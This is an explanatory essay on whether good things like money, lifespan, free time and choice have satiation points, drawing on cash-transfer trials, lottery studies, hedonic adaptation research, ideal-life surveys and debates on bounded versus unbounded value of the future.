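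In Germany, similar payments had a lasting effect. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40 and, at the start, lived alone on modest incomes. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46% to 110%. Their scores on an index of mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the control group. Eighteen months after the last payment, the difference was still 0.36.

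The parts of the index changed in different ways. Satisfaction with income was 0.68 standard deviations higher than in the control group after six months and 0.35 higher by the end of the payments. Once the payments stopped, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Satisfaction with work hardly changed at first, but it was 0.23 standard deviations higher by the end of the payments and stayed at about that level. Recipients also saved about a third of the money, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that people got used to the extra income but kept benefiting from the changes they made with it.

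Only 107 people received the German payments, and the researchers had not listed these wellbeing measures when they preregistered the trial. The contrast with the American result is still striking, especially since the American recipients were poorer and might have been expected to gain more. Bohmann and colleagues point out that the German recipients lived alone and controlled all the money, whereas the American households had three members on average. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and a stronger safety net.

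Gains in happiness lasted among poor women in rural Zambia, so poverty alone does not explain why the American gains faded. Researchers randomly assigned some of 90 communities to a government programme that paid cash to women in poor households. *Does Money Buy Happiness?* reports that the programme raised women's happiness by 7.5 percentage points after three years and by 10 points after four.

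### Lottery winners

Few experimenters can afford to give people large fortunes, so researchers study lottery winners instead. In the most famous study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. *Subjective functions* (2025) summarises the result: the winners were not generally happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. Many writers have cited this as proof that a fortune makes no lasting difference to happiness.

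The study is too weak to support that claim. With 22 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference. If winning had raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, as the German payments did, a study this size would have detected the increase less than a third of the time. The study was also cross-sectional, meaning the researchers questioned each person only once. They had no record of how happy the winners were before they won, so they couldn't tell whether the winners had become happier and then returned to their earlier level.

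Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini had much better data for *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2020). They surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. Because chance decides who wins, the groups should otherwise be alike. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

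Money therefore seems to have a more lasting effect on people's judgements of their lives than on their feelings, much as life evaluation rises more steeply with income than feelings do. Lindqvist and his co-authors attributed much of the gain to winners' greater satisfaction with their finances, but in Germany that kind of satisfaction faded. One possible reason for the difference is that lottery winners own their wealth outright, while the German recipients knew that their payments would stop.

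The results of other lottery studies conflict. Bohmann and colleagues review studies in which winning improved mental health, left it unchanged or possibly harmed it. Some of the studies found an increase in life satisfaction, and one found no increase.

### Set points and what happens after major events

Hedonic adaptation is psychologists' term for the gradual fading of feelings after a lasting change. In 1971 Brickman and Donald Campbell compared it to the way people stop noticing a smell. According to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, they thought people eventually return to a neutral level of feeling after any change in their circumstances. Their idea became known as the hedonic treadmill, because people on a treadmill keep walking without getting anywhere.

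According to set-point theory, each person has a usual level of happiness, which depends mostly on genes and personality. In its strongest form, the theory implies that no amount of any good can make a permanent difference to happiness. The psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues later proposed a weaker version, in which most people's usual level is positive, people adapt at different speeds, and the usual level itself can change.

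In panel studies, researchers interview the same people year after year, so they can compare a widow's answers with those she gave while her husband was alive. The review *A Summary of Current Findings on Quality of Life Domains* describes one such study in which marriage, divorce and widowhood had no long-term effect on wellbeing. Earlier work had found that people were still suffering two years after a spouse's death. Both results can be true if people recover slowly. Happiness also rises around the birth of a first child and then falls back to its earlier level.

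The evidence on marriage is less consistent. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites research that found lasting changes after marriage. Whether marriage appears to have a lasting effect can depend on the comparison researchers make. If single people become less satisfied as they get older, a married person whose satisfaction has returned to its pre-wedding level is still more satisfied than they would have been had they stayed single.

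Unemployment does more lasting harm. In the study that found no long-term effect of widowhood, unemployed people were still less happy after five years. Richard Lucas and colleagues, in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. On average, people who lost their jobs regained some but not all of their earlier satisfaction, even after they found new work.

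People also adapt only partly to disability, contrary to the popular belief that people with serious disabilities soon become as happy as they were before. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Lucas found large drops in happiness after people became disabled and little recovery in the following years. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated that people recover more, about 30% to 50% of the initial loss, depending on how severe the disability is. Both studies rely on people's own ratings, so some of the apparent recovery could come from people changing how they use the scale.

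*Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* distinguishes events outside a person's control, after which life satisfaction tends to recover, from events that partly depend on the person, such as job loss or divorce, whose effects may last longer. Disability does not fit this pattern well, because many people become disabled through no action of their own. A better explanation may be that some effects last because the change brings new difficulties every day. An unemployed person lacks company, a daily routine and a sense of purpose for as long as they are out of work, and a disabled person may be in pain every morning. A higher bank balance doesn't bring new pleasure each day unless its owner uses the money, as the German recipients apparently did.

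### Why feelings might fade

One explanation for adaptation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. Many of these programs learn from prediction errors, the differences between actual and expected rewards. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) proposes that joy and distress are such errors. On this theory, a reward feels good at first because it is better than expected. As a person comes to expect it, the error shrinks and the feeling fades. If the reward then stops, the outcome is worse than expected and the person feels distress.

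*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) gives a similar account. Under this account, a program that had learned everything about a perfectly predictable world would have no happiness, however large its rewards.

Experiments in which people gamble for money and rate their happiness every two or three rounds give this idea some support. The ratings closely follow how recent results compared with what people expected. But *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* also tested a simpler model, in which happiness tracks the total reward a person has received. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.59 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for the original researchers' model and 0.56 for the paper's new definition. An experiment like this can hardly separate the effect of doing better than expected from the effect of getting more.

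The German payments offer another test. Recipients had three years to get used to an extra €1,200 a month, and then they lost it. If the loss had felt as bad as the theory suggests, they should have become less satisfied with their income than the control group, but they were no less satisfied six and eighteen months later. They might have been unhappy for a few weeks before then, or knowing the end date might have prepared them.

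The theory of prediction errors describes how feelings fade, but it does not explain why evolution would have produced creatures that feel this way. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an answer in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treated evolution as if it were designing a scale of happiness that would lead an animal to make good choices. The scale is limited because it has a highest and a lowest level, and because the animal cannot feel very small differences on it.

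Suppose an animal can distinguish ten levels of happiness, and food supplies range from 0 to 100. If the ten levels cover the whole range, each one spans ten units, and the animal cannot tell a place that offers 52 units from one that offers 54. If it usually gets about 55, it would do better with a scale that runs from 50 to 60, where each level spans a single unit. When conditions improve and it usually gets 85, the scale has to move up, and 55 now feels terrible. Evolution would therefore favour feelings that depend on what the animal is used to and on what else is available.

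Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, argued that adaptation would be useful even without these limits, because it speeds up learning. They simulated simple creatures searching for food on a grid of 49 squares. Finding food earned a creature one point. The researchers also gave each creature an internal reward, which it used to decide where to go next. This was a weighted sum of three parts:

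internal reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − expected r) + w₃ × (r − aspiration)

Here *r* is the points from food, and the aspiration is a target the researchers set. With only the first part, the creature responds to food itself. The second part makes it respond to food relative to what it has learned to expect, and the third makes it respond to food relative to its aspiration. The table shows the average points the best creature of each type earned when the food stayed in one place for 2,500 steps, and when it moved every 1,250 steps over a life of 5,000 steps.

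| What the internal reward depends on | Food stays in one place | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Food alone | 1,322 | 840 |
| Food compared with expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Food compared with aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The creatures with an aspiration did well because every empty square disappointed them, so they avoided squares they had already tried and soon found the food. Creatures that cared only about food had no reason to prefer a new square to an old one, so they wandered. When the food moved, they also kept returning to where they had once been well fed, while the creatures that compared were quickly disappointed there and left.

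Creatures with this advantage could also become dissatisfied. In another simulation, creatures chose repeatedly among ten options whose payouts drifted over time. The most successful type raised its aspiration after every choice. It earned about 34,600 points on average, compared with 32,200 for the type rewarded only by the payouts, but its internal reward kept falling, so it became less satisfied as it earned more. When the ten options were nearly identical, the creatures that made comparisons were dissatisfied and earned no more than the others.

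These simulations show that dissatisfaction can help a simple learner, but they are weaker evidence about people. Dubey and colleagues assumed that happiness is the internal reward, so a creature with a high aspiration was bound to count as unhappy. When payouts were fixed, a standard method that tracks its uncertainty about each option also scored about 4,880 points, compared with 4,800 for the best of the comparing creatures. Dissatisfaction may therefore be useful mainly to creatures that lack a better way to explore.

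### Why short-run reactions reward escalation

If feelings respond to change, true value may depend on what people had before and what they compare themselves with, as well as how much they have now. A single curve *u(x)* leaves out the first two. The income curve partly avoids this problem because it mostly compares people who have had time to get used to their incomes. The problem remains when a developer fits a proxy to immediate reactions, such as ratings given moments after an experience.

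In a simple model, a person's reaction to an amount *x* of some good is *x − e*, where *e* is the amount they are used to. After each period, *e* moves a fixed fraction of the way towards *x*. If *x* stays the same, the reaction fades towards zero, so *x* has to keep rising for the reaction to stay the same. For example, if someone enjoys having an income 10% above what they are used to, and gets used to half of the difference each year, they need a 5% raise every year to stay 10% ahead. After 50 years, their income is more than eleven times as high, but their reaction is still 10% of what they are used to.

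A system that maximised the sum of these reactions would have a strong reason to escalate. Since each reaction equals the change in *e* divided by *a*, the intermediate steps cancel when we add the reactions up:

sum of reactions = (final *e* − starting *e*) / *a*

The total depends only on how much the person has got used to by the end, not on how long they enjoyed each level. Ten good years followed by a return to the starting point would add nothing to the total once the person had readjusted. The total also has no upper limit, even if the lasting benefit of the good levelled off long ago.

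If the system recorded only positive reactions, it could score even higher by repeatedly taking something away and giving it back, because it would record people's reaction to each return but not to the loss. People would be worse off, particularly since income losses tend to affect wellbeing more than equal gains, as Kaiser and Oswald note.

Evidence on unemployment, disability and Swedish lottery winners contradicts the model's assumption that people adapt completely. A change usually has both a temporary effect and a lasting one. Short-run data combine the two, because at first a person has had no time to adapt. Only later measurements can separate them, and the later effect can be smaller or larger than the early one. In the German trial, the effect on satisfaction with income after six months was almost twice the effect that remained at the end of the payments. Satisfaction with work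 had barely changed at six months, but a substantial effect appeared later and was still there a year and a half after the payments stopped.

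## How much do people want when nothing limits them?

Researchers have also looked for satiation points by asking people how much of a good thing they would choose if they could have any amount. These questions can cover amounts nobody has experienced, such as a lifespan of 500 years or a prize of a trillion pounds. But people have to answer from imagination, and what they say they want may differ from what would be good for them.

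### Ideal lives

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then 5,650 people in 27 (the final sample after exclusions; the abstract gives 6,239). Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. For happiness, 0 meant "only sadness, no happiness ever" and 100 meant the reverse. They also wrote down their ideal IQ and how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a pill kept them young. For the lifespan questions, they could answer "Forever".

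On average, people chose an ideal level of about 70 to 80 out of 100. More than a third chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness. The median ideal IQ was about 130, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, or 120 if people could take a pill that kept them young. With the pill, however, 29% of people in the first survey wanted to live forever.

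The answers about the pill varied a lot between the two surveys. In Peru, the median lifespan people wanted without the pill was 85 years in the first survey and 88.5 in the second, but with the pill it rose from 150 to 500. In China, the median with the pill fell from 199.5 to 120. This could happen if some people want a slightly longer life than normal and others want hundreds of years or eternity. The median then falls between the two groups, where few answers lie, and a small change in the groups' relative sizes can move it a long way.

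Hornsey and colleagues expected people to have more modest ideals in what they called holistic cultures, which have strong traditions of Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They reasoned that people in these cultures tend to see good and bad experiences as connected and always changing. In the first survey, the holistic group was China, Hong Kong, India and Japan.

| Ideal (first survey) | Holistic cultures | Other cultures |
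|---|---|---|
| Five personal qualities, average out of 100 | 74 | 80 |
| IQ, average | 118 | 127 |
| Lifespan, median | 85 years | 90 years |
| Lifespan with youth pill, median | 100 years | 150 years |
| Nine qualities of society, average out of 100 | 71 | 73 |

In the second survey, the gap in personal qualities was similar, the gap in IQ shrank to about three points, and the median lifespans were identical. South Koreans had the lowest personal ideals, averaging 64, and Mexicans had the highest, averaging 84. Personal ideals were also among the highest in the Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by this definition.

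Participants also chose ideal levels of nine qualities for their own country, including morality, equality of opportunity, technological progress and freedom from crime. The two groups of cultures did not reliably differ overall in these ideals. In most countries, people set somewhat lower ideals for society than for themselves. The average for society is hard to interpret because it combines "absolutely no crime" with "absolute ambition in all things", and many people might not want absolute ambition even in a perfect society.

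People in some cultures avoid the ends of rating scales, which could make their ideals look more modest than they are. Hornsey and colleagues replied that the cultural gap also appeared for IQ and lifespan, where people wrote in their own numbers, and mostly disappeared when people rated their ideal society on the same kind of scale. These are good reasons to think the cultures differ, but they do not explain why people everywhere stopped well short of the maximum. Careless answers explain little of this shortfall. In the second survey, 12% of participants did not select 100 when told to. Even if 12% of people answered at random, averaging 50, and everyone else chose 100, the overall average would be 94.

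### Ideal fortunes

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". The researchers used imaginary lotteries because people might otherwise turn down a fortune, thinking of the long hours, risks or crimes it would take to get it. Bain (2022) explained in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that participants chose among lotteries with the same odds of winning. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion in tenfold steps, and the largest was enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world.

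In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Between 8% and 39% of people in each country chose the top prize, and these people tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality and put the group first, such as Indonesia. The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China was an exception.

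Ten million dollars spread over 50 years comes to $200,000 a year before interest, and average happiness in the American phone data was still rising at that income. If the same pattern continued, the next prize up, worth $2 million a year, would add about four points of happiness out of 100. People who chose $10 million either did not expect this gain or thought something would outweigh it.

In *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel (2022) asked 333 people in the UK how much they would like to win in a lottery that could pay out any amount, up to all the money in the world. The answers ranged from nothing to a googol pounds (a 1 followed by 100 zeros). The median was £10 million, and more than three-quarters of people named an amount between £100,000 and £100 million.

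In another of their experiments, each person rated how happy they would be to win a single amount. Average ratings rose up to £10 million, then fell for £10 billion and £10 trillion, which suggests a single-peaked preference. But the shape of the curve depended on how people were asked. In the last experiment, 349 people rated twelve amounts one at a time, from no money to all the money in the world, and also chose between them in pairs. In the single ratings, 194 people belonged to a group whose average rating levelled off at £10 million and stayed flat up to £100 billion, which looks like satiation. When choosing between two amounts, 75 of those 194 fell into a group that kept preferring larger prizes up to £1 trillion, and 94 into a group whose preferences peaked at around £1 billion.

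The flat line had hidden two opposite preferences about enormous fortunes. One likely reason is that someone who gives £10 million the top rating of 11 cannot rate £100 billion any higher. The Gallup questions about happiness have a similar limit. For the whole sample, the estimated peak was £10 million in the single ratings and £100 million in the paired choices. In the sample, 23% of people kept preferring more. Similarly, Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that fewer than 25% of people overall chose the top prize in the 33-country survey.

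Economics textbooks commonly teach that wants are unlimited. Richard Easterlin used an American survey that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people's wants grow as fast as their possessions, so the gap between them never closes. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analysed the survey's full data, from 11,865 people over 16 years. They found that, on average, people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and about a third of people had none.

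The survey listed only ten goods, so those people may have wanted things that weren't on the list. In the same survey, only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so how much people consider enough seems to depend partly on when they live.

### The experience machine

People want enjoyable experiences for their own sake, unlike money, which they want mostly for what it buys. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great poem or being in love. While connected, they would believe it was real. Nozick thought people would and should refuse to connect, and many philosophers took this to prove that pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well. If people would refuse no matter how enjoyable the machine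 was, no amount of pleasure could make up for what they would lose by connecting.

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine when researchers present the scenario to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84% in a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers and 71% in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven. But about a third of those who refused in the 2014 study ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% objected that Nozick's original version let people out every two years, which they thought would be depressing.

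Others may have refused because of status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in 2010. He asked students to imagine that they had always lived in an experience machine, and to decide whether to leave it. In one version, their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another, they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third version didn't describe their real life. Weijers (2019) reports in *There's No Place Like Home* that students found the life in Monaco no more attractive than the undescribed one, and that reality appealed to them less when De Brigard told them it would be nothing like the life they knew.

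De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he still explained their choices by this preference, together with a dislike of risk. The original experiment had only about 24 students for each version. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the students knew, so their reluctance to leave might be sensible.

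Weijers's surveys suggest that status quo bias only partly explains why people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine, though he had earlier argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that it was the best explanation. Removing distracting details from the scenario raised the share who favoured the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger added 12 points, and changing the story so that neither option was the stranger's status quo added another 12.

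In a later survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 Americans said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same story but were also told that all their family and friends had already decided to enter machines of their own, and 68% of them said they should accept. Much of the reluctance therefore seems to come from not wanting to leave other people behind. The change also shows that it would be hard to estimate a general exchange rate between pleasure and other goods from answers like these. None of the surveys tested whether the value of pleasure levels off, since a person could think that more pleasure is always better and still refuse to give up their friends for it.

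### What modest wishes say about satiation

People who choose $10 million over $100 billion at the same odds, or 75 out of 100 over the full 100, prefer less. If extra amounts merely stopped helping at some point, people would be indifferent between that amount and any larger one. The preference for less is puzzling with money, because the winner of $100 billion could keep $10 million and give away the rest.

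Some people may have given modest answers because they cared about fairness or disliked the idea of being greedy. Haesevoets and colleagues asked participants to divide points between themselves and another person. Those who kept preferring larger prizes tended to divide the points more selfishly and scored higher on greed. But Bain found that people who chose the $100 billion prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, although they did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

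People may also have been thinking about side effects. A life with "no sadness ever" might mean feeling nothing when a parent dies. A prize of £10 trillion is several times what the UK economy produces in a year, and people might expect it to cause chaos. The question about the youth pill left open whether the person's family could take it too, so some people may have chosen 120 years to avoid outliving everyone they loved. If people were taking these harms into account, we can't infer from their answers how much they would want without the harms.

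People's present lives probably influenced their ideals as well. An ideal lifespan of 90 years is only a little above current life expectancy. Hornsey and colleagues also found that people who considered themselves richer than average had slightly higher personal ideals, as expected if people start from what they have and adjust upwards. Ideals formed this way could keep rising as people's lives improve. Someone who now wants to live to 120 may want to live longer once they reach 119, just as the richest millionaires seemed no closer to having enough.

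The scales may also have affected the answers. Participants chose their ideal IQ after seeing a diagram that labeled 130 "above average intelligence", and the median answer was 130. The happiness scale had a maximum but no natural unit, so two people who chose 75 might have had quite different lives in mind.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hornsey suggested a more favourable reading, that people who choose moderate amounts may have accurate intuitions about how to live well, since very large amounts of some good qualities can be harmful. This may be right, but it needs evidence from people who have those amounts. The surveys of very rich people give little sign that a large fortune makes its owner worse off.

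### From one life to a whole future

Even if these personal limits are real, and nobody benefits from more than 120 years of life or $10 million, the value of the future could still be unlimited, because there could be more people. If each life can add at most *c*, then *n* lives can add up to *n* × *c*, which has no upper limit unless the number of lives does. This assumes what philosophers call the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Many people reject that view, but the surveys do not help settle whether it is right, because their questions were about the quality of a society, not how many people it should contain.

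Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill examine the question in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They use lotteries to measure how good a future is, as in the holiday example, setting human extinction at 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically achieve at 1. A future worth 0.6 is exactly as good as a 60% chance of that best future and a 40% chance of extinction. A view is bounded if it sets an upper limit on how good any possible world can be, and unbounded otherwise.

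One test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives in our solar system, without war and with almost no suffering. If value is unbounded and grows in proportion to resources, this future is almost worthless compared with what humanity might achieve, even though it sounds close to ideal. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would capture only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

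Conclusions like this are one reason to prefer a bounded view. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are also "fussy", meaning that few of the futures we might end up with would achieve even half of the possible value.

One kind of bounded view caps the value of the whole universe. The universe is enormous and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a curve is almost a straight line, as Bernoulli's logarithmic curve is for small bets. In practice, this view gives the same answers as the unbounded one.

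Another kind of view limits only the value of the difference that humanity makes. If the limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia can get most of the way to it. The value of a future also depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. Suppose that *x* star systems' worth of good things have a value of 1 − 0.4^*x*, and that bad things have negative value by the same formula. One star system's worth of good things, in an affectable universe of about 10²² stars, then has a value of 0.6, and larger amounts approach 1. The view can either value the goods and the bads separately and add the results, or subtract the bads from the goods and value what remains.

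| Future | Unbounded | Bounded, goods and bads valued separately | Bounded, bads subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | almost 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Good lives around every star, nothing bad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but with one star system's worth of bads | almost 1 | 0.4 | almost 1 |
| Goods and bads on a vast scale, with goods ahead by one star system's worth | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.6 |

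If the view values goods and bads separately, a civilisation that fills the universe loses more than half its value when one part in 10²² of it is bad. The value of its goods is already near the upper limit, so adding more goods cannot make up for the loss. Almost no large civilisation could avoid that much harm, so the view's standard is very hard to meet.

Subtracting the bads first makes the view much more forgiving, but it leads to the strange result in the last row. On this view, a future with galaxies full of suffering is as good as a common-sense utopia because its goods slightly outweigh its bads. Without that small surplus, it would be no better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this makes the view implausible. They add that the view may favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad a future can be, because a small chance of a terrible future could then outweigh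 a large chance of a wonderful one.

If someone offered humanity a guaranteed common-sense utopia, hoping instead for a gamble with a 40% chance of extinction would seem bizarre. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They also distinguish hoping for the gamble from choosing it, since it might be wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons to doubt the intuition. First, people are often insensitive to scale, for example when they say how much they would pay for a charity's work, so they may fail to appreciate how much better a vast future could be. This would be a mistake only if scale matters that much, which is the point in dispute. Second, something like the hedonic treadmill may distort our ideas about utopia. If so, we would get used to a future that now seems nearly perfect and then see how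 much better it could be. But people can get used to conditions that are as good as they first seemed.

Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the values that the views assign to a future. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. If all three views are equally likely, the average is about 0.53. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view, and nothing in the views supports that assumption. The methods of comparison that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible give the unbounded view more influence, at least when the choice is between futures better than extinction. Even so, MacAskill (2025) says in *Better Futures* that he is not arguing for abandoning common sense, especially when an abstract argument recommends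 something that seems wrong or harmful.

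## Which good things have a peak or a threshold?

In 2011 the psychologists Adam Grant and Barry Schwartz argued that every positive trait, state and experience has costs that eventually outweigh its benefits as the amount increases, so a graph of benefit against amount looks like an upside-down U. If they are right, people who choose moderate ideals are wise to do so. Their claim goes further than Aristotle's, since he exempted courage and justice. It is also hard to test, because the usual statistical method finds peaks in data that have none.

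### Food

The evidence for a peak is clearest in eating. As people eat a food, it becomes less pleasant relative to foods they haven't eaten, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. This happens whether or not they are full, according to *Savoring Satiety*. Changing the dish therefore makes people want to eat more. In an experiment described in *Sensory specific satiety*, people ate 60% more at a four-course meal than at a single-course one. Patients with amnesia show the same effect, so it doesn't depend on remembering what they just ate.

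How pleasant something smells can also depend on the state of the body. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes an experiment in which Michel Cabanac asked people who had been fasting to rate the smell of orange syrup repeatedly for an hour. They kept finding it pleasant, but when the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings fell steeply over the same period.

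Researchers in these experiments changed what people ate and observed how they responded, so the evidence is causal. But the peak applies to one food at one sitting. It shifts when another dish is served, and the person is hungry again by the next day. The most pleasurable amount also may not be the healthiest. Researchers have tried to help people lose weight by giving them a less varied diet, but the long-term results are inconclusive.

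### False peaks

Most other claims about peaks come from surveys in which each person reports one amount and one score. Researchers usually fit a quadratic curve, *y = ax + bx²*, and conclude that there is a peak if *b* is reliably negative. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) showed that under realistic conditions this method can find a false peak 100% of the time, even when the true curve is *y = log x*, which never stops rising.

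A quadratic cannot level off, because once it starts to flatten, it has to turn down. Suppose wellbeing rose exactly with the logarithm of income, and a survey covered incomes spread evenly from almost nothing to $100,000. The best-fitting quadratic would peak at $80,000 and then fall. If the incomes were spread evenly up to $1 million, the peak would be at $800,000. Under these assumptions, the peak is always at four-fifths of the highest income surveyed.

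*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) gives a recent example from a survey of creative workers, in which moderate users of AI seemed to be the most creative. On a seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply with AI use among the light users, and fitting that rise forced the curve to bend down among the heavy users. When Simonsohn removed the light users but kept every heavy user, the decline disappeared.

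His alternative, the two-lines test, fits one straight line to the low amounts and another to the high amounts. The result counts as evidence of a peak only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and both slopes are statistically significant. The lines don't have to meet, because forcing them to can produce false peaks. In the survey of creative workers, the test showed no significant peak (p = 0.81).

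A reader, Yair Heller, found a case in which the first version of the test reported false peaks about 20% of the time because the data were noisier in one part of the range than in another. Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise. Even a real downward slope doesn't show that the larger amount caused the lower score, since people with a lot of something may differ from everyone else in other ways.

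### Free time

*Having Too Little or Too Much Time* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021) applied the two-lines test to two American surveys. In the first, 13,639 working people reported how much free time they had on a working day and how satisfied they were with their lives. Satisfaction rose with free time up to two hours and was then flat. In the second, 21,736 people, including many without jobs, described everything they had done the previous day and rated their lives on the 0-to-10 ladder. Ratings peaked among people with roughly two to five hours of free time and were lower among those with more.

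The two results may be compatible, because only 3.5% of people in the first survey had more than five hours, compared with 48.1% in the second. The second survey also allowed Sharif and colleagues to separate different kinds of free time:

| Kind of free time | Change in ladder score per extra hour, at low amounts | Where the line breaks | Change per extra hour, at high amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
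| All | +0.068 | 3.4 hours | −0.041 |
| Spent alone | +0.05 | 2.5 hours | −0.05 |
| Unproductive | +0.059 | 3 hours | −0.044 |
| Productive | +4.09 | 0.2 hours | +0.032 (not significant) |
| Social | +0.033 | no break | +0.033 |

Productive time here means exercise, hobbies and other activities that at least 90% of a separate group of raters considered worthwhile. Neither productive nor social time had a peak, so it would be misleading to say that people can have too much free time without also saying what they do with it.

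The decline is also small. Someone five hours past the break would score about 0.2 points lower on the ladder, and the amount of free time accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in people's scores. Illness or depression could explain some of the decline, since either can make people less satisfied and leave them with more free time. Sharif and colleagues had no data on mental health. The curve remained when they left out unemployed people or people over 66, but for those checks they used the quadratic, which cannot distinguish a decline from a plateau.

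In an experiment meant to get closer to cause and effect, 2,565 people imagined having a fixed amount of free time every day for at least six months. They expected to feel worse with 15 minutes a day (5.52 out of 7) than with three and a half hours (6.00). With seven hours they expected 5.88, but the drop from three and a half hours was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

A second experiment, with 4,046 people, also specified how they would spend the time. Going from three and a half hours to seven lowered the expected score from 5.30 to 4.90 if the time was unproductive, and raised it slightly, from 6.08 to 6.20, if it was productive. However, the instructions described unproductive time as wasted and unfulfilling, so people would naturally want less of it. Participants also only imagined the six months and did not live through them.

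### Choice

Having more options can make people less likely to buy something and less satisfied with what they choose, an effect psychologists call choice overload. In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a table of jams in an expensive grocery shop. When the table held six jams, 30% of the shoppers who stopped there bought one. When it held 24, only 3% did. In another of their experiments, people who chose a chocolate from 30 rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average, while those who chose from six rated theirs 6.3.

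*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger selection was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Scheibehenne had repeated the jam experiment in a German supermarket and found no overload. Published experiments were more likely to show overload than unpublished ones, as we would expect if journals favoured surprising results.

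An average of zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In one experiment with chocolates, people who already had a clear idea of what they wanted did 0.36 standard deviations better with 16 options than with four, while people without a clear idea did 0.72 worse. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: the options are complicated, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they like, or they want to choose with little effort. After accounting for these conditions, the paper found a significant overall effect.

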